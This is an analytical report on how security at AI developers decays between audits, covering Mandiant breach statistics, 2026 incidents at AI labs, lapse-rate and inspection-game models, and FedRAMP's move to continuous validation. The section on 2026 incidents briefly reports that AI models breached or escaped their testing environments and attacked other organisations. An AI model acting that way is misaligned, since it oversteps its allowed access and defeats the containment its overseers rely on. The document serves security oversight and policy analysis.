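A late patch is more dangerous when attackers move quickly. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the latest yearly report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of work investigating break-ins in 2025. It estimates that attackers first exploited a flaw an average of 7 days before its patch was released. The average was 63 days after release in 2018 and 1 day before release in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

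A negative figure means that, on average, attackers began exploiting flaws before the software's maker released a patch. If attacks begin on June 1 and the patch comes out on June 8, the time to exploit is minus 7 days. Because the figure is an average, a few extreme cases can pull it down. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 100 days before it, the mean is about minus 7 days, even though companies had three days to patch nine of the ten flaws. The figure also covers only exploited flaws, and attackers never use most of the flaws that researchers find.

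Even so, the change undermines regular scanning, a common way of checking security. When the average gap was 63 days, a company that scanned its machines every month and patched promptly would usually have fixed a flaw before attackers exploited it. With an average gap of minus 7 days, the scan can come too late however promptly the company acts. A scanner typically compares the installed software with a list of known flaws. A flaw that only the attackers know about isn't on the list, so the scanner reports the machine as healthy even while an intruder is using it.

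A yearly audit has the same limitation. An auditor who samples patching records might find that the company installed every patch on the day it came out, and rightly report no exceptions. The intruder could still have entered a week before one of those patches was released. Hourly scanning would not have helped during that week. The company would have needed defences that work against unknown flaws, such as keeping the weight servers off the internet or putting a second, independent layer of protection in front of them.

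Fast patching is still worthwhile because more attackers exploit a flaw once it is public. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft released the patch in late July, and three more did so afterward. A company that took a month to install the patch would have been exposed to all five.

### How long intruders stay

Mandiant also measures dwell time, the time between when an intruder enters and when the intrusion is detected. The median in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Companies that noticed the intrusion themselves took about nine days, and those that learned of it from outsiders took 25. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had taken jobs under false identities.

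The espionage figure matters most for model weights. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. If a spy entered on June 1, the day an auditor signed a clean report, and went undetected for the median time, the company would discover the intrusion on October 1. In that time, even a connection limited to one megabyte per second, the kind of cap that some of RAND's experts favoured, could carry out about ten terabytes.

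The records might not survive that long. Many companies keep their logs for 90 days, so the entries from June 1 would disappear at the end of August, a month before anyone looked for them. Kutscher described intruders who used a program called BRICKSTORM and stayed for nearly 400 days. They hid on network devices, such as routers, that cannot run ordinary security software. After a case like that, neither the company nor its auditor could reconstruct how the intruder got in, and any finding about the period would lack the logs needed to support it.

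The median probably understates the problem, because Mandiant can only count intrusions that someone eventually detected. Its clients are also not typical companies, because they called for help after an incident. Ordinary checks can also miss cases like the North Korean workers. The employer hired them, issued their logins and approved their access, so an auditor who tested those approvals would find them in order.

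### AI and the discovery of flaws

Most intrusions in 2025 still came from human mistakes and badly run systems, and Mandiant did not consider AI the direct cause of that year's breaches. Attackers were already using AI, for instance to write more convincing messages and to search compromised machines for passwords. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is now also helping them find a way in faster.

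The clearest example happened at OpenAI on July 23, 2026, when researchers at the security company Hacktron AI found a flaw connected to Discourse, forum software made by another company. Using Anthropic's Claude, they got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and from there into the company's private code repositories, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The researchers reported what they found, which an intelligence service would have had no reason to do. OpenAI then fixed the flaws, cancelled the affected logins and paid them a $6,500 bounty.

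July 23 was 23 days after the end of the period that OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers. The flaw may well have existed during that period. If so, OpenAI's defences had not changed, but capable researchers had now examined them using Claude, which made the search easier. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and this one does not show how much Claude contributed and how much the researchers did. But criminals have similar tools. In November, as three technology suppliers disclosed that hackers had broken in, Arghire reported that attackers were using AI-assisted software to automate and speed up their attacks.

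AI can also weaken unintended defences. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, which was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some would-be thieves. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) points out that AI agents can now sift through that much material. The repository could therefore become less safe without changing. OpenAI responded that the repository does not hold the model weights or critical details of the models, and that much of the most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. The risk is therefore mainly to algorithmic insights.

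Defenders can use the same tools, and a developer has an advantage over outsiders because it can search its own code without breaking in first. If it finds and repairs flaws faster than attackers find them, AI would slow this kind of decay. Public evidence so far covers only individual incidents, so it does not show which side is faster.

### Changes at AI developers in 2026

Several other incidents in 2026 show how quickly a developer's security, or outsiders' knowledge of it, can change. None involved a known theft of model weights.

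On October 13 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to look up which executives were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. These are allegations, but they illustrate a weakness that scans of machines cannot detect. An engineer's loyalties can change while his access remains in order. An AI assistant that can search a company's internal documents also speeds up a spy's work, as it does the work of honest employees.

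A fault at one supplier can weaken security at several AI developers at once. In July 2026, Anthropic said that one of its most powerful models had breached a system during safety testing, soon after a similar incident at OpenAI (International Business Times, *An OpenAI Model Recently Breached Its Testing Environment, Raising Security Concerns*, 2026). In August, Ofonagoro wrote that incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly involved the same outside testing firm (*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, 2026). A developer that checked only its own configuration could miss a fault at such a firm. The problem extends beyond AI. Curbstone (2026), a payment software company, cites Verizon's latest study of data breaches as finding that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier.

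Competition can also weaken security between inspections. Months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, two employees warned executives that security was inadequate. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI also initially dismissed several flaws found by independent researchers, though it now says it acts promptly on such reports. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This is one former employee's opinion, and OpenAI says it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states.

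Security can also improve abruptly. In August a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reported that on November 2 the company announced a "security sprint" with outside researchers. If this work succeeds, a report whose coverage ends in June will understate how secure the company was in December. But engineers also changed many systems in a short time, and each change could introduce a new mistake. A customer who reads the June report in December can't tell whether the improvements outweighed any new mistakes.

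### What carries over to AI developers

No public data show how fast security decays at an AI developer. Nobody outside these companies knows what share of their controls would still pass six months after an audit. The incidents of 2026 can't be used to estimate this rate, because outsiders know only about those that became public, and most of those concern one company that journalists were watching closely.

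Mandiant's time to exploit is the available figure that applies best to AI developers, because they buy many of the same servers, network devices and office programs as everyone else, with the same flaws. It is a poorer guide to the specialised software they use for training, which fewer people outside the industry have examined.

Mandiant's 122-day figure is a better guide for model weights than its 14-day figure, because a criminal demanding a ransom has to reveal the intrusion, while a state stealing weights has no reason to. A developer with good monitoring might catch a spy sooner. It might also never catch one, and the median would not include that case.

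Verizon's percentages should not be applied outside the payment card industry, because they come from hotels, shops and banks assessed against a standard with hundreds of detailed checks that no AI developer has to meet for its model weights. The ranking of which controls lapse most often applies more widely, because testing, patching and keeping an inventory are repetitive jobs everywhere, and RAND's security levels also depend on them.

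It is hard to say whether security would decay faster or slower at an AI developer than at a card company. Developers have more money than most hotel chains, skilled staff and a few very valuable files to guard, all of which could slow the decay. But their researchers work with the weights every day, on a growing number of clusters, while a card company can keep card numbers on a few isolated systems and leave those largely alone. Faster decay therefore seems more likely at a developer that is growing quickly, though no data exist to confirm this.

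A developer could measure how much its own security weakens between inspections by having its assessor return unannounced halfway through the year, repeat the tests and publish how many controls still passed. The yearly Illinois audits will not produce this figure unless a company volunteers it.

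## Calculating what an inspection interval leaves exposed

Even without a measured rate at which AI developers' security decays, a simple mathematical model can separate the effect of the inspection interval on exposure from the effect of other factors, such as repair speed. Engineers use the same model for safety equipment whose faults stay hidden until someone tests it.

### Decay after a passed audit

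Suppose every control works on the day of the audit, lapses then occur at random at a constant average rate of λ per year, and nobody notices a lapse before the next audit. The probability that the audit's finding still holds after t years is e^(−λt). Over an interval of T years, the finding holds for an average share of (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT) of the time.

Verizon found that 27.9% of payment card companies met every requirement at their interim check in 2019, which can be used to estimate a lapse rate. The figure has the weaknesses already described, and treating it as the share still compliant after a full year is generous because the checks took place before the year was up. On that assumption, e^(−λ) = 0.279, so λ is about 1.28 lapses a year and the half-life is 6.5 months. A company would be fully compliant for about 56% of the year on average, which is also the chance that its certificate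 would still be accurate on a random day.

Other years in Verizon's series give quite different half-lives. The 2016 figure of 55.4% implies 14 months, and the 2023 figure of 14.3% implies just over four. The calculations below use the 2019 figure only as an example.

The rate is high partly because the lapse rates of the card standard's many controls add up. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example from safety engineering in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. Engineers who test a component once a year would find a hidden failure in it about once every 56 years, but in an installation with 25 such components they would find one about every second year. With hundreds of controls, a company will have frequent lapses even if each control is very reliable.

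### Faster checks and faster repairs

A company can check its controls between yearly audits. If it checks them every T days, a lapse begins on average halfway between two checks, so it stays hidden for T/2 days. The repair takes r more days, so the average lapse lasts D = T/2 + r. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* applies the same formula to hidden faults in safety equipment.

At 1.28 lapses a year, the company runs for about 286 days (1/λ) between the end of one lapse and the start of the next. The share of time it spends in lapse is D/(1/λ + D). This approximation is good as long as the interval is short compared with 286 days.

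| Time between checks | Share of time in lapse, 30-day repairs | Share of time in lapse, 2-day repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| 30 days | 13.6% | 5.6% |
| 3 days | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| 1 hour | 9.5% | 0.7% |

A company that checks monthly and takes 30 days to repair faults would still be in lapse almost 10% of the time if it checked every three days instead. If it kept the monthly checks but repaired faults in two days, it would be in lapse 5.6% of the time. Moving from three-day to hourly checks barely reduces the time in lapse while repairs take a month. A developer that advertises hourly monitoring therefore tells its customers little unless it also publishes its repair times.

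Security specialists have reached similar results. The FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM*, a guide to measuring how much controls reduce risk, calculates that a control with one lapse a year is about 91% reliable if the lapse lasts 36 days and about 98% if it lasts seven. In its worked example, a company checks a firewall every 90 days, so the average lapse lasts 45 days even if the company repairs each fault as soon as it finds it. The guide acknowledges that real organisations often can't do this.

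### Checks that miss things

Suppose each inspection finds an existing lapse with probability β, rather than with certainty as assumed so far. (Much of the literature on inspections uses β for the probability of missing it.) The average delay before detection becomes T(1/β − 1/2). On average, half an interval passes before the first inspection, and another 1/β − 1 intervals pass before an inspection finds the lapse. If monthly inspections each find half of existing lapses, the average delay is 45 days instead of 15.

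Frequent checks can make up for weak ones. If a company runs a check every three days and it finds only half of the lapses, the average delay before a lapse is found is 4.5 days, compared with about 15 days for a perfect monthly check. This holds only if each check has an independent chance of finding the lapse. A scanner that does not cover a forgotten server will miss lapses on it every time.

With checks every three days, two-day repairs and a 90% detection rate, the company is in lapse about 1.3% of the time if the misses are random. If the checks instead always find nine kinds of lapse in ten and never find the tenth, lapses of the tenth kind last until the yearly audit, about six months on average. The company is then in lapse about 7% of the time, more than five times as much, with the same detection rate. For this reason, Rausand and Lundteigen's formula for imperfect tests separates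 the faults a test can find from those it can't. Lundteigen and Rausand also warn, in *Testing and Maintenance*, that manufacturers' figures for β may need verifying under the actual test conditions.

### When the violator chooses the date

Accidental lapses happen regardless of the audit schedule, but people can time deliberate violations around it. If the auditor comes on a known date each year, a manager who wants to skip two-person approval for two weeks to meet a release date can start the morning after the auditor leaves. The auditor will then never see the violation in progress, though the logs might reveal it later if they are complete and unaltered.

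If visits are random, there are no dates when a developer can be sure inspectors won't come. If visits average one a year and each day is as likely as any other, the chance of at least one during a given fortnight is 1 − e^(−14/365), or about 4%. The chance rises to about 37% if visits average one a month, and about 86% if they average one a week. To reach 95%, inspectors would have to come every four or five days on average. Surprise inspections of data centres are feasible today, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

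Random visits take longer on average than regular ones to find accidental lapses. By chance, some gaps between them are long, and a lapse is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. With random visits that average one a month, the average wait for the next visit is a full month, compared with half a month for evenly spaced ones. It makes sense to run automated checks at short, regular intervals against accidental lapses and add random visits against deliberate ones.

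Air pollution data show that people respond to published monitoring schedules. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites take measurements only every sixth day, and publishes the dates in advance. Using 13 years of satellite data, *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found that particle pollution near these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% in counties whose recent readings were close to the legal limit, and disappeared when a monitor was retired. Local governments were also 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning on monitored days, which suggests that some were helping to time the reductions.

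The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found a similar pattern, with pollution about 9% higher on offline days at sites that measure every third day. But it was also about 4% higher on offline days at sites meant to measure daily, which have no scheduled days off to explain the difference. The inspector general did not find malicious behaviour at any specific site, but recommended restricting access to the schedule, and the EPA agreed.

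These effects are modest on average and largest where failing would be expensive. An AI developer that was close to failing would have much more reason to plan around its auditor than one that expected to pass easily.

### Inspection games

Mathematicians have studied this contest, called an inspection game, since the early 1960s, at first for arms control. An inspector who can't check everything faces an inspected party that might gain by breaking the rules, and each plans around the other. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, show why neither can settle on a fixed date if the inspected party can't see the inspection happen. If the inspector always came on 1 June, the violator would start on 2 June, and the inspector would then move to 3 June.

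Much of this work concerns timeliness, meaning how soon the inspector finds a violation. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) models a case where both sides decide step by step. After each visit, the inspector chooses the next date, and the inspected party decides whether to start a violation or wait. A thorough inspection at the end of the year finds any violation still going on. The violator wants the violation to last as long as possible before detection, while the inspector wants to keep that time short.

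If the violator can see each visit and every visit detects any violation under way, the inspector's best plan is to space the visits evenly. With k visits between the yearly inspections, a violation then lasts at most 1/(k + 1) of the year. Keeping the dates secret doesn't help the inspector here, because the violator can wait for a visit and start when the inspectors leave. Randomness helped against the 14-day violation because it ended by itself, and the manager could not rule out a visit during those 14 days.

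Inspections that can miss violations should come earlier in the year. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) calculated the best dates for two visits in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*. If each visit has a 50% chance of missing a violation and there are no false alarms, the best dates are the ends of the third and sixth months, and a violation can be expected to go undetected for six months. With evenly spaced visits, at the ends of months four and eight, a violation that began on the first day would go undetected for seven months on average. An early visit is useful even if it misses the violation, because more chances to catch it remain. They also concluded that false alarms change the best dates so little that planners can ignore the effect.

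Secrecy does help when the violator can't tell that an inspection has taken place. An assessor with permanent access to a developer's logs, for instance, could examine them without anyone noticing. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, give the solution that Diamond found in 1982 for perfect but unseen inspections:

| Inspections between yearly audits | Expected length of a violation if the violator sees them | Expected length if the violator does not |
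|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 1.8 months |
| 11 | 1 month | about 16 days |

For a single unseen inspection, the inspector draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and inspects once a fraction 1 − e^(−U) of the year has passed. If the audit year starts on 1 January, a draw of 0.5 puts the inspection on 24 May. The latest possible date is 19 August, because the year-end audit will soon find anything that starts after that.

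A fixed quota of visits has another weakness if the inspected party can count them. In the game that Dresher published in 1962, the inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a variation in which the inspector publicly commits to a random strategy and the other side obeys the rules "as long as inspections remain". An AI developer whose contract allowed one surprise visit a year would know, after a visit in March, that it faced no more inspections until the next year began. The random visits in the fortnight example avoid this because only their average number is fixed, so one visit does not help the developer predict the next.

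The probability of detection also has to be high enough for the penalty to deter. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) includes a simple case in which a violator gains d if undetected and loses b if caught. The violator should expect a net loss if the probability of detection is above d/(b + d). Monthly random visits have a 37% chance of catching a fortnight-long shortcut, so the penalty must be at least 1.7 times the gain. Yearly random visits have a 4% chance, so the penalty must be about 26 times the gain. If a fine of $1 million, the Illinois maximum for a first violation, were the only penalty, monthly visits would deter only fortnight-long shortcuts worth less than about $585,000, and yearly visits only those worth less than about $39,000.

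### What theft changes

In all these timeliness games, the inspector gains by finding a violation sooner. Rothenstein and Zamir's example is a factory that pollutes a river. They mention that the damage may become irreversible in extreme cases, but their calculation assumes it grows steadily with each day of delay. The theft of model weights is always irreversible, so detecting it a day after the copying ends is hardly better than detecting it a year after.

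Avenhaus and Krieger's 2020 book also covers games with a critical time, in which the inspector wins only by finding the violation within that time. One example is a smuggler who needs a single night to cross a strait, so a patrol the next night is useless. For model weights, the critical time is how long a thief needs to copy them.

A developer should therefore care about its total exposure over the years as well as its compliance on an average day, because one successful theft is enough and even a small share of time in lapse can add up to a large risk. Suppose an attacker tries to get in at random times, once a month on average, and succeeds whenever there is a lapse but not otherwise. With checks every three days and two-day repairs, the developer is compliant almost 99% of the time, yet the chance of a theft is about 13% in one year and about half over five years. With 30-day repairs,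 the chance is more than half in the first year. The real risk is lower than these figures because most lapses don't open a path to the weights.

Limiting connections to one megabyte per second would restrict how much a thief could copy during a lapse. With checks every three days and two-day repairs, a lapse lasts at most five days, enough to copy about 0.4 terabytes. With 30-day repairs, it could last 33 days, enough to copy almost three terabytes. Repairing lapses in less time than it takes to copy the weights would therefore bring an extra benefit that the compliance percentages do not show. This benefit depends on the limit staying in place, and a thief could still collect the weights in pieces over several lapses.

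### Testing the assumptions

The constant rate is the easiest assumption to doubt, because staff relax after an audit and prepare for the next one, and a new cluster can bring a dozen faults in a day. A single survival figure doesn't show when in the year the lapses happened. If all the card companies that lapsed had done so evenly over the first three months, average compliance over the year would have been about 37%, compared with 56% in the model and about 91% if they had lapsed evenly over the last three months. Verizon's finding that fewer than half of organisations could keep their controls in place even for a few months suggests that much of the decay comes early, in which case 56% is too high.

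Verizon's data contradict the assumption that lapses are independent. In 2023 the average card company failed about 20 of roughly 450 checks. If each check had failed independently at that rate, about one company in a billion would have passed them all, but one in seven did. Failures evidently cluster in badly run companies, so an industry average is a poor guide to any particular developer.

Lapses also cluster within a company, because controls depend on one another. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025) treats auditing and updating as controls because other controls' reliability depends on them. Suppose two layers of security protect the weights and each is down 5% of the time. If the lapses are independent, both layers are down for about 22 hours a year. If the lapses always have the same cause, such as an administrator who stops installing updates on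 both layers, both are down for about 18 days a year. RAND's higher security levels call for several independent layers, and the value of those layers depends heavily on whether they really are independent.

The model also assumes that whoever runs the checks reports them honestly. The EPA's inspector general pointed out that the state and local agencies that operate pollution monitors could switch them off on days they expected bad air, and that the EPA lacked the capacity to spot this in so much data. A developer that runs its own checks has the same opportunity. If it conceals a lapse, β is zero for that lapse, and more frequent checks by the same developer will not shorten it.

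## How FedRAMP moved from monthly scans to continuous validation

The US government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the largest public experiment in making a company's own security checks useful to outsiders. It dates from 2011 and is part of the General Services Administration. A cloud provider goes through one security assessment, and any agency can use the results to decide whether to authorise the provider's service. Agencies then use the service for years, so they need to know whether the findings still hold. FedRAMP used to rely mainly on monthly scans and a yearly assessment. In 2026 it began to replace them with checks every few days, target times for repairs, and assessors who test the checking process.

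### Monthly scans and a list of open flaws

FedRAMP took the idea of continuous monitoring from NIST's Special Publication 800-137, a 2011 guide for federal organisations. Under the guide, an organisation should decide what to monitor and how often, collect and analyse the data, respond to what it finds, and revise the plan as conditions change. Controls that change often or protect something critical need more frequent checks, but the guide sets no single interval. FedRAMP chose a monthly interval for most of the work, and the programme's original plan, *Proposed Security Assessment & Authorization for U.S. Government Cloud Computing*, already listed monthly scan reports.

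Under FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025), a provider scans its operating systems, web applications and databases every month against an up-to-date list of known flaws. It enters each flaw it finds in a "plan of action and milestones", a list of open problems and how the provider intends to fix them. It uploads this plan and a fresh inventory of its machines to a shared repository, where agency officials review them and decide whether they still accept the risk. The officials see the raw scan files only if their agreement with the provider requires it. Under the older process, providers had 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one.

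A provider that runs, for example, 1,000 servers built from the same system image can scan a sample instead of every server, provided an assessor attests that the sample is large enough and the agency approves the method.

An independent assessor tests the service once a year. If the provider runs the scans for this assessment, the assessor must watch them run or verify the results another way. The provider must also supply evidence that nobody has changed the scanner's settings since the assessor approved them. These rules gave the older process some protection against doctored scans, but a scan could be a month old when an agency relied on it.

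Providers that stopped reporting faced a slow sequence of penalties. Before the 2026 rules came out, FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers* proposed that FedRAMP tell all agencies the first time a provider failed to share the monthly information or hold the monthly meeting. FedRAMP would publish a summary after the third failure and revoke the provider's certification at the fifth. A provider would need 12 months without a failure to clear its record.

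### Why a month became too long

On June 10, 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets the order in which federal agencies must fix security flaws. Priority depends on whether the affected system is open to the public, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much damage an attack could do to the system. Agencies had to update their policies by August 7, and from December 7 they must evaluate and repair flaws on the directive's timetable.

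Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) told providers that the monthly process was "insufficient" and could not give agencies the assurance they would now need. A provider can't repair a flaw within days of it appearing if the next scan is three weeks away, and attackers now often start exploiting flaws before a patch exists. The scans were also too narrow. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), one of the new sets of rules, criticises earlier guidance for concentrating on flaws from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. That catalogue won't include a network connection that an engineer has forgotten, which is just as useful to an intruder.

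FedRAMP had planned to make the new vulnerability rules mandatory on June 1, 2027, with a grace period until January 1, 2028. After CISA's directive, it moved the date to December 7, 2026. Until March 7, 2027, a provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

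The older system was weak because it scanned slowly and because it depended on long written descriptions of how a service protected its data. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported that federal reviewers in 2024 complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" for one of Microsoft's biggest cloud products. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected sensitive data moving between its servers, and the reviewers could not vouch for the product's security, but FedRAMP authorised it. Daily scans would not have helped, because the reviewers could not tell how the service worked.

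Some providers have resisted the new timetable, saying they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, replied that such companies should not be selling to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers* reports another concern among critics of the mandate, that providers may focus on satisfying the automation and reporting rules without becoming much more secure. Coalfire sells assessments to providers, so it has a commercial interest in how demanding the rules are.

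### Key Security Indicators

FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on June 24. They replace much of the older guidance with individual rules that use the words "must", "should" and "may", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. "Must" is binding, while "should" is an expectation that a provider can depart from for a good reason. Under one rule, for instance, providers should meet CISA's deadlines for repairing flaws that are already under attack. FedRAMP interpreted this in its June notice as a requirement "unless there are valid technical reasons not to do so".

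The rules cover two routes to certification. The older, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of controls, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027. The newer, 20x, dates from March 2025. Services fall into four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D correspond to the former Low, Moderate and High. Class C is the most common, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026).

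FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists, by subject, short statements of the security results that providers on the 20x route should demonstrate. One is that "each user or device can only access the resources they need". Providers should also keep tamper-resistant logs, manage configurations automatically with reviews for drift, and monitor suppliers' software for new flaws. They must be able to generate a real-time inventory of their machines automatically. That could help with the forgotten server, since keeping an inventory was one of the tasks Verizon's card companies did worst.

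Like the SOC 2 criteria, the indicators leave the provider to design its own controls. The provider sets a goal for each indicator and builds a process to check that it is meeting the goal. For the access indicator, it might write a script that lists every account able to read a server's files, compares the list with current staff and their roles, and flags any account that nobody has approved. Other indicators need human judgement, such as the one that calls for regular review of whether executives support the company's security goals.

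### How often providers have to check

Most indicators use the word "persistently", which doesn't specify an interval. The vulnerability rules supply the numbers:

| What the provider checks | 20x Class B | 20x Class C | Rev5 Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether machines are working as intended and documented | Must, every 7 days | Must, every 3 days | Must, every month |
| Samples of similar machines, for flaws | Should, every 7 days | Should, every 3 days | Should, every 3 days |
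| Everything likely to drift, for flaws | Should, every month | Should, every 14 days | Should, every 14 days |
| Everything unlikely to drift, for flaws | Should, every 6 months | Should, every month | Should, every month |
| Procedures and other non-machine resources | Must, every 3 months | Must, every 3 months | Must, every 3 months |

A 20x Class C service has to check its machines at least every three days, so if the check works, a fault stays hidden for a day and a half on average. On the Rev5 route, the required interval is still a month, even for Class D services, whose failure would hurt agencies most. Rev5 providers should look for flaws more often, but with a valid reason they can keep to a monthly cycle for much of the work. Only a few dozen services hold 20x certifications, so monthly checks remain the compulsory minimum for most of the market.

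Human routines have the longest interval between required checks. If staff stop following an approval procedure the day after a quarterly review, three months can pass before anyone has to check again.

The rules also require providers to treat any failure of their detection and response processes as a vulnerability. If a script crashes and leaves its last good result on display, the provider has to record, rate and report the crash. The same applies to an out-of-date description of a control. But the provider runs the checks, so this rule can't reveal what the provider misses or hides.

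### From finding a flaw to fixing it

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires a provider that finds a flaw to evaluate whether an attack could reach it from the internet, whether anyone is likely to be able to exploit it, and how badly that would affect agencies. The provider must assume that attackers can automate the attack unless it has evidence that they can't. A machine can be reachable even if it has no internet connection of its own. For example, if a website passes visitors' messages to a database, a harmful message can reach the database too.

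The provider rates the potential effect on agencies from N1 to N5. N1 means minimal effects and N2 narrow ones. N3 means disruption at one agency. N4 means disruption at several agencies or a debilitating effect on one, and N5 a debilitating effect on several. At Class C, the provider should finish the evaluation within five days of detection and then lower the rating within these times:

| Rating | Likely exploitable and reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable but not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
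|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

All of these repair times are "should" rules, and the shortest at Class D is 12 hours. The provider can meet them without eliminating the flaw if it reduces the flaw's likely effect enough to lower its rating, for example by filtering the harmful messages while it waits for a patch. If it hasn't removed or fully neutralised a flaw within 192 days of evaluation, or doesn't intend to, it must list the flaw as "accepted" and explain why.

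This way of sorting flaws saves effort because, in FedRAMP's view, most flaws that scanners detect are unlikely to be exploitable in practice. But it also gives providers a reason to judge flaws optimistically, since a provider that rates an N4 flaw as unlikely to be exploited can extend its target from four days to 64. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgements will count against a certification, but it may learn of a misjudgement only after an intruder has used the flaw.

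### Reports, change notices and incidents

At least once a month, providers must send agencies a readable report of what they found and fixed. At Class C, providers should also keep a machine-readable history and update it every 14 days. The reports must give agencies enough information to judge their risk without including details that would help an attacker.

FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) also requires providers to send a broader summary every three months. The summary covers accepted flaws, major changes made or planned, and any reportable incidents (or an attestation that there were none). Class C and D providers must meet with agencies to discuss it, and Class B providers should. Agencies must review every summary. Existing 20x services must start sending these summaries on January 1, 2027, and existing Rev5 services on April 2, though both have grace periods.

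Davis Wright Tremaine summarises FedRAMP's separate rules for deliberate changes. Routine changes, such as regular patching, need no notice. For an "adaptive" change, which brings no substantial new risk, the provider notifies FedRAMP and agencies within 10 business days after finishing. A "transformative" change could alter an agency's view of the risk, so the provider must give notice 30 business days before starting, again with final plans 10 business days before starting, and twice more afterwards. FedRAMP encourages the provider to have an assessor review the plans first. These rules help with the cluster that goes online the month after an audit, at least if it belongs to the certified service and the provider classifies the change correctly.

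FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) sets the shortest deadline in the new rules, requiring a Class D provider to send its first report of an incident rated N3 or higher within 15 minutes. Class C providers have one hour for the same incidents, and Class B providers have six. Previously every provider had an hour for any incident, so the new deadlines are stricter for Class D and more relaxed for Class B. No 20x service has reached Class D yet, and Rev5 services don't have to follow the incident rules until January 1, 2027, with a grace period until June 1.

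The 15-minute deadline starts only after the provider has decided that the incident is reportable and has either rated it or chosen not to. An unrated incident counts as N5. The deadline therefore doesn't limit how long a provider takes to detect an incident. A provider can still report on time after a spy has gone unnoticed in its network for 122 days, the median for espionage in Mandiant's data.

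### Assessors who test the process

A SOC 2 auditor might check whether two people approved each of 25 accesses to a server. Under the 20x rules, the assessor examines the process that is supposed to check every access. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, written for the second phase of the 20x pilot, requires assessors to test whether the provider's automated and human checks are effective, complete and protected from tampering, and whether they cover every resource on the provider's list. Assessors must also determine whether these checks consistently produce the result the provider claims.

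Assessors must not rely on screenshots, copies of configuration files or other static output, except to judge whether the process that generates them is accurate. A screenshot can show that a setting was right when it was taken, but not that anyone would have noticed if the setting became wrong an hour later. To test the account script from the earlier example, an assessor could create an unapproved account and see whether the script flags it. The assessor could then read the code, find out who can change it, and compare the machines the script covers with the inventory.

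This method avoids the main problem with small samples, because a working script would flag every access that lacked a second approval. But a mistake in the script affects every result it produces, so the assessor has to be good at reading code as well as records. The assessor's knowledge can also become outdated between the regular reassessments of the checks that FedRAMP requires, because a provider could alter a script or add machines that it doesn't cover.

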